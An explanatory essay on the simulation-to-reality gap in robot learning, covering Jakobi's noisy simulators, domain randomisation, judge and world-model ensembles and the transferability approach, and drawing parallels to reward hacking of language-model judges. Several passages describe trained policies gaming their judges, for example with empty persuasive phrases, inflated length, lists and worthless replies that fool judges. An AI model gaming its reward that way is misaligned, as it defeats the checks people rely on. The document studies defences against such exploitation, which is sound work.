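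To get exclusivity, the engineer varies every implementation aspect so widely that no controller can benefit from relying on it. To get robustness, the engineer varies the base set features less, by roughly as much as the model might be wrong. Fitness is averaged over several trials, so the winning controllers are those that do well under every version. If the variation is too great, no reliable controller evolves, but the engineer finds this out in simulation rather than on the robot.

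The variation has to occur between trials as well as within them. The jittering light seeker's simulator was full of randomness, but every trial had the same excess of noise, so the controller could rely on that excess. We can estimate the difference using approximate figures from one of Jakobi's simulators, in which a trial lasts 15 seconds, with ten updates a second, and a wheel's speed may be wrong by up to 1 centimetre per second in either direction.

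If the simulator draws a new error at every update, the 150 errors in a trial nearly cancel out, and their average is typically about 0.05 centimetres per second. The robot drives almost straight every time, so a controller that never corrects its course can do well. If the simulator draws one error and keeps it for the whole trial, as Jakobi's did, the typical size is 0.58 centimetres per second, about twelve times as large. The robot then veers steadily left in some trials and right in others, and only a controller that corrects its course will score reliably.

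### Minimal simulations on real robots

Jakobi's first test was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and has to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the simulator moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing a side wall. This resembled a real junction in front and to the sides, but behind the robot was a solid wall where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width and length, the robot's starting angle, its wheel speeds and the response of its sensors.

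A simulated run of about 1,000 generations took four hours and replaced more than 17 months of real driving. Jakobi tested one typical controller on the real robot, and it made the correct turn in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 centimetres.

In the second test, a camera robot suspended from a gantry had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and ignore a white square. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved directly on the hardware were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely when a set of lamps above the arena flashed at different rates. Jakobi's simulator assumed only that black walls give brightness values from 0 to 13 and white shapes 14 or 15. In each trial, the exact values within these ranges changed over time, changed as the robot turned,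 or stayed constant. The floor and ceiling could take any value. Under the flashing lamps, the controller evolved in this simulator succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. One of the five failures occurred while Jakobi was blocking the light with his body.

These success rates are impressive, but they measure how reliable two controllers were, not how often the method produces a good one. Jakobi did not evolve controllers in the same simulators without the variation, so the experiments do not isolate its effect. In the gantry task he also changed the type of neural network, because the earlier type never became reliable in the varied simulator. The improvement over the earlier controllers therefore has at least two possible causes.

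A third robot walked on eight legs driven by sixteen motors. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi calculated its speed with a deliberately crude rule. Each leg's movement counted towards the speed of its side of the body, and the lower the leg was, the more it counted. Under this rule even a leg in the air moves the robot a little, which is unrealistic. But to go fast, the simulated robot has to press down the legs that are moving in the useful direction and lift the others, as a real robot must do to walk.

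Reliable controllers evolved in about 14 hours. Jakobi reports that they made the real octopod walk, turn away from obstacles and back off after a collision, but he gives no success counts. He found no need to vary the physics and randomised only the order of the test phases. The experiment is therefore not evidence for randomisation. It illustrates a different remedy, in which the designer shapes the judge so that it gives its highest score to behaviour it models well. Jakobi notes that this may not work for other robots, because the designer has to know in advance what successful behaviour looks like.

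### Choosing what to vary

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to vary or how. Engineers may need many experiments and a lot of fine-tuning to find out, which automatic optimisation is supposed to spare them. They consider legged robots especially difficult. Their own four-legged robot walked about three times as far in simulation as in reality. It suffered from poorly modelled slipping and from unstable gaits that magnify small errors, and it is not obvious what noise would imitate either problem. They instead use a few real trials to learn which behaviours the simulator predicts well.

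Others have tried to make the choice less dependent on the engineer's judgement. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton left the simulator unchanged and added random noise to the controller's own connection strengths each time a controller was built from its genes. A simulated four-legged robot had to climb over a wall. To imitate a reality gap, Stanton then tested the controllers with randomly varying friction, which had not been present during evolution. Only the controllers evolved without the noise got significantly worse.

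Controllers evolved with noise beat those evolved without it in about 76% of random pairings under the new friction, but they had already won 75% under the old friction. Most of their advantage therefore came from climbing better in general. The test didn't use a real robot.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, take up the question of how much to vary. They evaluate the same population of $s$ controllers twice, with fresh random conditions each time, and compare the two rankings:

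$$IV = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{|r1_i - r2_i|}{s-1}$$

Here $r1_i$ and $r2_i$ are controller $i$'s positions in the first and second rankings. The measure is 0 if the random conditions make no difference to the order, and about one third if luck alone decides it. In their experiments with simulated walkers, evolution coped with variation that had a very large effect on the rankings. It coped much better with noise in the robot's movements than with changes to its starting posture. Robots evolved under variation often did better in unvarying conditions too.

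An engineer can use the measure to detect when selection has become mostly random. But the measure contains no information about the real robot, so it cannot show whether the variation covers the simulator's actual errors.

### Domain randomisation

Roboticists now use this approach widely under the name domain randomisation, mostly with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Current work still distinguishes, as Jakobi did, between what varies from trial to trial and what varies within a trial. *No More Blind Spots* (2025), which trains a two-legged robot to cross difficult ground, draws new masses and inertias for each episode and adds some other disturbances at every step. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) randomises friction, masses and the centre of gravity for a robot called Bolt, explicitly to stop the policy from exploiting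 artefacts of the simulator.

Jakobi had warned that too much variation can prevent any reliable controller from evolving. One answer is to widen the ranges as the policy improves. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) starts the ranges at zero and widens them by 1% of their final width whenever the simulated robot finishes an episode without falling and stays close enough to its target speed. Otherwise, it narrows them by 1%. OpenAI's robot hand used a similar automatic expansion, according to Aljalbout and colleagues.

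Ranges that are too wide can still make a policy overcautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a humanoid robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the reference ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. The errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed. The forward-speed result fits Meeden's advice to err on the side of more noise, but the 1995 Khepera marks do not clearly support it. Double noise matched reality slightly better than no noise in one task and slightly worse in the other.

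*PIN-WM* (2025) attributes the overcaution to drawing each parameter uniformly from a range, without checking that the combination is realistic. The policy then has to prepare for far more worlds than could exist. *PIN-WM* is a world model with built-in physical laws, for tasks such as pushing objects without gripping them. Policies trained on varied copies of the model, all of which obey those laws, transferred to a real robot. Most world models have no friction or mass setting for an engineer to vary, so this method requires building such quantities into the network first.

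Aljalbout and colleagues describe domain randomisation as one of the most popular ways of coping with the reality gap. They connect it with the robot hand, with four-legged robots that cross rough ground, and with drones that beat human champions at racing. But they also cite the drone project and some of the same walking robots as successes for system identification, which means measuring the real machine and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Because these projects combined several remedies, we cannot tell from them how much randomisation contributed.

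The survey gives randomisation a secondary role in its general recipe. It recommends that engineers first make the simulator as accurate as they reasonably can, then train the policy to cope with the remaining gap, test it on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) goes further and adapts legged robots' policies inside a movement model learned from real data, instead of relying on fixed randomisation ranges.

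### Randomising a learned judge

An engineer could also randomly vary a language-model judge's prompt wording, its rubric, and the choice of model. There is little direct evidence on whether this works. The most informative experiment varies the rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "well-organised" or "mentions the main side effects". The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

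*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. All 16 responses to a prompt were scored on the same shortened rubric, because scores from different rubrics would not be comparable. This resembles Jakobi's rule of holding conditions fixed within a trial and changing them between trials. The policies were Qwen3 models of three sizes, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and more expensive model than the judge, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions as a substitute for ground truth.

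Without dropout, the usual overoptimisation appeared. On medical questions, the largest policy's score from the stronger model peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger model's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, in per cent:

| Policy size (parameters) | Medical: full rubric | Medical: 30% dropped | Medical: 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | Science: 30% dropped | Science: 50% dropped |
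|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in nearly every case and did no harm in the one where it didn't help, but it only slowed the decline. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Its peak without dropout was 67.5%, which was higher than the late average of every dropout run, so stopping at that peak would have given a better result. But an engineer needs the stronger judge to know when to stop.

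Dropout has a limited effect, perhaps because it does not change a response's average score. If a response satisfies seven of ten equally weighted criteria and the reward uses five chosen at random, the response may score anything from 0.4 to 1.0, but its average is still 0.7. The same holds for every response, so dropout does not change which one has the highest expected score. In Jakobi's simulators, by contrast, variation lowered the average score of exploits by making them fail in some trials. Dropout only makes the reward less steady for a response that fools the judge on one criterion, especially if its advantage comes from that criterion alone. Yang and colleagues offer this unsteadiness as an intuition for why dropout helps, not as an established mechanism.

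Duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which raised the stronger model's scores further at the same dropout rate. Jakobi faced a similar problem, since his method works only if the designer finds every implementation aspect that a controller might use.

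The judge could also be randomised, because different judges lead policies into different habits. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same rubrics with five different judges. Its score on a set of medical questions rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of responses that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share after training was only 16%. Switching between judges at random might discourage a habit that one judge rewards much more than another. Liu and colleagues did not test this; they used either a single judge or the combined scores of two.

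Switching between judges should work against exploits that fool few enough of them. As a simple model, suppose that each question goes to a judge drawn at random from a pool, that any judge rewards honest responses 40% of the time, and that training copies responses in proportion to their reward. An exploit that fools a quarter of the judges earns less than honest work, so the ratio of exploiting to honest responses is multiplied by 0.625 each round. An exploit that fools more than 40% of the judges still spreads.

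Real judges may share enough weaknesses that a policy could still exploit a pool of them. Zhao and colleagues' ten worthless replies fooled Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet 44% of the time on average, so a pool of those four would have kept rewarding them.

There is even less evidence on randomised prompts. Hiding the question from one of Zhao and colleagues' judges ended its false positives on school arithmetic but helped much less on open-ended questions. Randomly including or omitting the question would presumably make some exploits unreliable and leave others almost as effective as before.

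### Does the designer have to name the error?

One explanation for this record is that randomisation protects only against the kinds of error the designer has thought of, because someone has to write the code that varies each property, such as friction or lighting. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots to move like people, partly supports this. Its developers knew that the ankle joints of the Atlas robot tended to stick, so they randomised joint friction. On another robot, the Unitree G1, the policy learned to hold its ankles stiff. This was harmless in simulation, but the real robot stumbled whenever a foot landed at an unusual angle. The developers added rough ground to the simulator only after seeing this problem on the hardware.

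Their solution also shows that the explanation is too strict. Without improving the model of the ankle, they made the ground rough, so the simulated feet landed at many different angles and stiff ankles no longer gave an advantage. Jakobi's Khepera simulator left out momentum, but he expected controllers that tolerated steady errors in wheel speed to tolerate the missing momentum too, and the one he tested did. So a designer can guard against an unknown error by varying something else, provided the variation disturbs the policy in a similar way to the error. If no variation in the simulator does this, sampling more versions of the simulator will not help, because they all contain the same error.

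The same reasoning applies to learned judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases and random noise. Randomising the judge can reduce the average reward a policy gains from a bias only if that bias varies between draws. Dropping criteria changes which of the judge's marks count, but the same model still assigns them, with the same bias towards long or confident answers.

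The remaining errors in Yang and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. After the largest policy trained on the full science rubrics, 37.3% of all criteria in the later test were marked as met by the training judge but not by the stronger model. Dropping half the criteria during training reduced this share only to 29.5%. The experiment cannot show how much of the remainder came from the judge and how much from badly written criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) blames the criteria at least in part, arguing that dropout leaves a rubric's defects in place, and proposes finding and repairing them before training.

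## Using several judges and penalising disagreement

If a judge is picked at random each time a response is scored, the response's reward over many draws is the average of the judges' scores. With enough compute, an engineer can run every judge on every response, which gives that average at once and also shows how much the judges disagree. If their scores differ widely, at least one judge must be wrong, so the engineer can reward such responses less. The judges in such a group, called an ensemble, may differ in their equations, random starting points, training data or the round of retraining that produced them.

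### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose $J$ judges give a response $y$ the scores $r_1(y), \dots, r_J(y)$. The reward could be their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their spread:

$$\bar r(y) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} r_j(y), \qquad \min_j r_j(y), \qquad \bar r(y) - \lambda\, s(y)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The minimum and the penalised mean are pessimistic because they rate a response the judges disagree on below its average score.

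In this invented example, three judges score four responses, and $\lambda$ is 1:

| Response | True quality | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Unusual good answer | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8.0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Exploit that fools judge A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

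Used alone, judge A would give the highest score to the exploit that fools only that judge, whereas all three rules rank it last. But all three rank the shared exploit first, because the judges make the same mistake and their agreement looks like confidence. Of the two good answers, the unusual one is better and has the higher mean, but both pessimistic rules rank the ordinary one higher.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the difference mathematically. Let each judge's error be $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the judges, $u_j$ is private to judge $j$, and all these parts are independent of one another. Then

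$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges reduces the part of the error that is private to individual judges, but not the part they all share. Shared error doesn't make the judges disagree, so a penalty on disagreement can't reduce it either.

They also derive a limit on how much a search can exploit. If the errors are normally distributed, and we ignore any constant that the judges add to every response's score, the winner among $K$ candidates overstates its own quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared with the other judges, the limit for a search through 1,000 candidates is 3.7 with one judge and 2.6 with infinitely many. Even with infinitely many judges, the limit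 returns to 3.7 when the search covers a million candidates. Adding judges with shared errors therefore lets an ensemble withstand a larger search, but no number of them makes it safe against an unlimited one.

### Several physics engines

In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, Boeing and Braunl (2012) evolved robot controllers in several physics simulators at once. Domain randomisation varies the parameters of one simulator, whereas separate simulators can also differ in their equations and in how they calculate motion. The engineer therefore gets a range of plausible outcomes without having to invent it. Boeing and Braunl report that the resulting controllers can be transferred directly to a physical robot.

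*Bridging the Reality Gap* describes a similar experiment with the Nao, a small humanoid robot. A ball kick was evolved in two simulators, on the reasoning that each should expose behaviour that exploits a weakness in the other. The kick transferred to the real robot "with reasonable fidelity". That is a loose standard, and a kick is an easier test than sustained walking because it is over quickly.

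Physics simulators also share errors. Most treat robot links as rigid, and Aljalbout and colleagues add that they typically simplify contact to save computing time, reducing it to points, simplified friction, or springs and dampers. A gait that needs perfectly rigid legs could score well in every simulator that treats links as rigid.

### Disagreement between world models

An engineer can create an ensemble of learned simulators by training several networks from different random starting points. The networks should disagree most where data are scarce, which is also where a policy is most likely to find errors. Two earlier methods established this approach. PETS (2018) planned with an ensemble of learned models, and MOPO (2020) subtracted the model's uncertainty from the reward.

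Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, took this to real hardware. They trained a world model on recorded movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and then trained a walking policy entirely inside the model, in imagined runs of 100 steps. Five output heads on one shared network each predict the robot's next state. The model uses their mean as its prediction, and the policy's reward at each step is

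$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $u$ measures the disagreement between the five predictions.

The strength of the penalty affected how the real robot behaved. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policy earned high imagined rewards, but the robot walked unsteadily and often collided with things. With $\lambda = 2$, it stood still or made small, useless movements. With $\lambda = 1$, it walked stably.

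Li and colleagues also varied the mix of simulated and real recordings. The scores on the real robot, on a normalised scale, were:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| World model trained on 1 million simulated steps | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| The policy that collected the recordings | 0.79 |
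| A policy trained directly in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 |

The best mix beat the conventional simulator by 0.03, which is no larger than the uncertainty Li and colleagues give for its score. Every world-model policy in the table used the penalty, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the penalty contributed. Performance fell when real recordings made up more of the data. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of risky behaviour, such as failures, in the recordings, and a world model trained on few falls has little basis for predicting them.

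*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the set-up in simulation. A larger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated rewards, but it also lowered the imagined reward. A smaller gap alone therefore doesn't show that the penalty helped, since a robot that stands still can have a gap of zero.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested the released version of Li and colleagues' world model. Disagreement between the heads ranked the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps (1 would be a perfect ranking), but it was much too small to indicate how large the errors were. If the spread of the heads' predictions were an accurate standard deviation, 68% of outcomes would fall within one spread of the prediction, but only 4.6% did.

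The spread was too small by a factor that grew during a run, from 6.6 after one step to 31 after 100. A stronger penalty could compensate for a constant factor, but here a penalty set correctly for the first step would be almost five times too weak by the hundredth.

One cause is that the heads are not independent enough. Each shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can differ only in what they predict from the same internal state. When Singh trained five separate networks instead, their calibration at 100 steps was twice as good, though they were still far too confident. The other cause is that the released code feeds the average prediction back to every head after each step, which stops their disagreements from building up. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised the figure from 4.6% to 33%.

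Singh also trained policies inside rebuilt versions of the model, using 10,000 recorded steps that contained no falls. In three versions without an ensemble, the policies earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 in the released model. In a separate physics simulator, these policies fell in every trial, while the policy from the released model fell in 10% of trials. Adding five heads and the disagreement penalty did not solve the problem, because one policy then stood still and another fell every time.

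In a further version, trained on 6 million steps, the penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking. The policy learned to exploit this by ending each imagined run immediately, which shortened the runs from 228 steps to one. Singh attributes part of this version's failure to mistakes in its training, and the audit did not use a real robot. Li and colleagues' hardware results remain valid, but the audit casts doubt on whether the method will work as well with other data without careful tuning.

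### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) argued that ensembles of reward models were an effective defence, based on experiments in which a model supplied the preference labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a more mixed conclusion.

They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members all came from the same run.

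Eisenstein and colleagues first had to put the scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula ignores any constant added to all of a model's scores, so if one model's scores were all ten points higher, they would almost never be the minimum. They therefore added a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The reward models scored similarly in ordinary tests. On summaries, those of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different summaries, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time, so their errors evidently differed in ways the accuracy test did not detect.

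Combining the models into an ensemble helped. A larger reward model, used as the reference, rated the selected summary higher than one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. The rule for combining scores mattered less than whether the members came from different pretraining runs. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

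Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from their starting point and exposed more exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies under weaker and stronger penalties for moving away from that starting point. Among the policies that moved furthest, the larger reward model's scores could fall even as the training reward improved. This decline was clearest with single judges, but it also occurred in many cases with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. When the members came from different pretraining runs, it occurred only with the smallest members. Using the language model PaLM 2 as the reference instead revealed more declines. The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the judges and probably shared some of their errors.

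Some exploits survived even in the most varied ensembles. Policies trained to be helpful began writing about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When policies were rewarded for factual consistency, their summaries instead became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

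The judges shared an error about the longer summaries because people slightly preferred length and every judge extended that preference beyond the data, as in Gao and colleagues' example of answer length. Training each judge from a different random seed changes many details of the network, but it doesn't add human ratings of summaries twice as long as those in the data.

### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models costs about five times as much as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *WARM* (2024), which averages the models' parameters instead of their scores:

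$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_j$$

The engineer then runs a single network with parameters $\bar\theta$. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), this makes scores more reliable on responses unlike the training data. But the single network gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Averaging also requires each parameter to play a similar role in every member. In practice, this means the members must start from the same pretrained model, so the method gives up the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

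Ensembles can also save computing by sharing most of the network between members, as Li and colleagues' world model does. *UMM-RM* describes a comparison of two such designs for reward models. One added only a simple output layer for each member, while the other used LoRA, which gives each member small trainable adjustments throughout the network. The LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better. This fits Singh's result, since in both cases the ensemble was better when its members had more parameters of their own.

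### Judges from different model families

If separate pretraining runs help, judges from different developers might help more, since they also differ in design and training data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this on school arithmetic in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote a solution, and a language model acting as judge then answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

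When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy learned similar empty phrases that earned high rewards from most of the judges.

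The failure is more informative because averaging logarithms already penalises disagreement somewhat, so a single judge giving "Yes" a very low probability would have cut the reward sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. A plain average of the probabilities would be 75%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much language-model judges have in common. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.391. If $\rho$ is that correlation, a panel of $J$ judges is worth about

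$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which for these nine gives 2.18. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.56. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 test items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Requiring all the judges to agree would stop more exploits than averaging their scores does. The four judges considered earlier accepted Zhao and colleagues' ten worthless replies 44% of the time on average, but the strictest accepted them only 12% of the time. If all four had needed to accept a reply, these replies could have succeeded at most 12% of the time. But requiring agreement also rejects good work more often. If each judge independently rejects 5% of correct answers, a panel of four rejects 19%. A policy could also learn to concentrate on the worthless replies that still pass.

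### Checking for shared errors

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. If the true quality of the responses changes by any amounts that average zero, and every judge's error changes by the opposite amounts, every score stays the same. In the invented example, three scores of 9 could come from an excellent response or from a poor one that fools all three judges.

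The engineer therefore needs outside information. A stronger model is the usual substitute, but it makes errors of its own. If it underrates a response, all the judges appear to overrate that response, which looks just like an error they share. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the judges with two references and keeping only the pattern of errors that appears in both comparisons. This works if the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, which is more plausible when the references are an exact answer checker and a language model than when they are two similar language models.

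A small amount of ground truth helped Rentschler and Roberts' policy more than three extra judges did. They went back to having the policy judge itself, but included the correct answer in a fraction of the judge's prompts so that it would no longer accept persuasive phrases as a solution in those prompts. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

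## Learning where the judge is wrong

A real trial can reveal an error that several judges share, which comparing the judges would miss. The transferability approach, which Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed for walking robots, leaves the simulator unchanged and uses a few real trials to train a second model. This model predicts how far simulation and reality will differ for a given behaviour. Evolution then selects for behaviours that score well in the simulator and are predicted to transfer to the real robot.

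### A map of one reality gap

Mouret and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot with eight motors, built from a kit. Two numbers between 0 and 1, $p_1$ and $p_2$, determined its whole gait. The angle of motor $i$ at time $t$, in seconds, was

$$\alpha_i(t) = \frac{5\pi}{12}\Big(s_i\,p_1 - p_2\sin(2\pi t - \phi_i)\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the leg, and $\phi_i$ puts the two motors of each leg a quarter of a cycle apart. So $p_1$ sets the robot's posture and $p_2$ the size of its steps. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

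This is the robot mentioned earlier whose evolved gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 in reality over ten runs. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, more than their average, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

The gaits had only two parameters, so the researchers could map the whole gap between simulation and reality. They tested 5,500 gaits in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot, and filled in the rest by interpolation. The simulated map had four main peaks, whereas the real one was noisier and had only one important peak. In one corner, gaits that went far in simulation did very badly in reality. But the two maps shared a small region where many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was good enough to find a decent gait, provided evolution stayed in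 that region.

### Ten tests instead of 5,500

The transferability approach tries to find such a region with about ten real tests. It describes each gait by three features of its simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. When a gait is tested on the robot, the difference between its real and simulated trajectories gives a measured disagreement $D_j$. For an untested gait $x$, the method predicts the disagreement by averaging the measured values, giving more weight to tests of similar gaits. In its usual form, this is

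$$\hat D(x) = \frac{\sum_j w_j D_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{d(x,x_j)^k}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two gaits' descriptions and $k$ sets how quickly a test's influence fades.

Evolution then selects for both a long simulated distance and a small predicted disagreement. It favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both, rather than adding the two into one score. A population of 40 evolved for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the robot tested the candidate that differed most from the rest, which gave the predictor a new data point. At the end, the researchers set a minimum for predicted transferability and took the fastest simulated gait that met it.

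In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret report a distance of 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres on the robot after 11 real tests. The gap had shrunk from 88 centimetres to 10, and the real distance had more than doubled. They also report 200,000 simulated evaluations, but the settings above would produce only 8,000, so their figures may describe a somewhat different set-up.

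Mouret and colleagues compared the approach with several rivals, running each at least ten times:

- evolution directly on the robot, with 20 real tests
- evolution in simulation alone
- evolution in simulation, followed by ten steps of fine-tuning on the robot
- a model of the real distance, fitted to a few real tests

The transferability approach produced the best gaits on the real robot, by a statistically significant margin. Fine-tuning helped, but its gaits were still much worse than these. Using the fitted model worked better than simulation alone, but not significantly better than evolving gaits directly on the robot.

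The method did not find the best gaits. Some gaits it missed covered about 1,500 millimetres in reality, so its typical result was more than a quarter short of what the robot could do. One reason is that $D$ ignores the direction of the error, so a gait that walks much further in reality than in simulation counts as badly predicted, just like an exploit. And if the simulator rates an excellent gait as poor, selection does not favour it. Keeping a policy close to its starting point similarly sacrifices some good policies.

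### Are a judge's limits easier to learn?

Mouret and colleagues give two reasons for learning the simulator's limits instead of building a better judge from the same tests. A replacement judge would also be imperfect, so evolution would probably exploit its errors too. It would be much harder to learn than the simulator's limits. Learning to predict a robot's walking distance from its control settings amounts to rediscovering the mechanics of jointed bodies, and a few trials are unlikely to be enough. But a simple rule may be enough to recognise a bad prediction. For example, many simulators make robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height would catch this.

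Learning the judge's error exactly is as hard as learning how to correct the judge. If $S$ is the judge's score, $V$ the true value and $\varepsilon = S - V$ the error, anyone who knew $\varepsilon$ exactly could subtract it from $S$ to get $V$. The transferability approach saves effort because it needs only a rough idea of the error's size.

That is enough only if the judge is accurate for at least some good policies and the policies it misjudges have something recognisable in common. The maps show that the first condition holds for this robot. If the good regions had not overlapped, the predictor could only have steered evolution towards gaits that were well predicted but mediocre.

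The experiment supports the argument less strongly than its result might suggest. Mouret and colleagues call the problem simple because it has two parameters and many good solutions. The competing method that learned a new judge trained it only on real tests, so the comparison does not show whether those tests would have been better used to repair the simulator.

Later work shows that the approach can handle more complicated robots. Cully and Mouret report successes with four-, six- and two-legged robots, using no more than 25 real tests. Their own six-legged robot, which had 18 motors, learned several hundred gaits in a single run that needed only a few dozen short tests on the robot. Each gait took it to a different spot, and among gaits that ended near one another, evolution favoured those predicted to transfer better.

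### When the policy exploits the predictor

Once evolution rewards predicted agreement, the predictor is part of the judge, and a policy can exploit the predictor's errors too. The averaging formula can never predict a disagreement larger than the largest measured so far, and for a gait unlike any tested one, its prediction approaches the average disagreement across all tests. A completely new kind of exploit would therefore look about as trustworthy as a typical tested gait. Testing the most unusual candidate on the robot every 20 generations partly makes up for this by adding measurements where the predictor has the least data.

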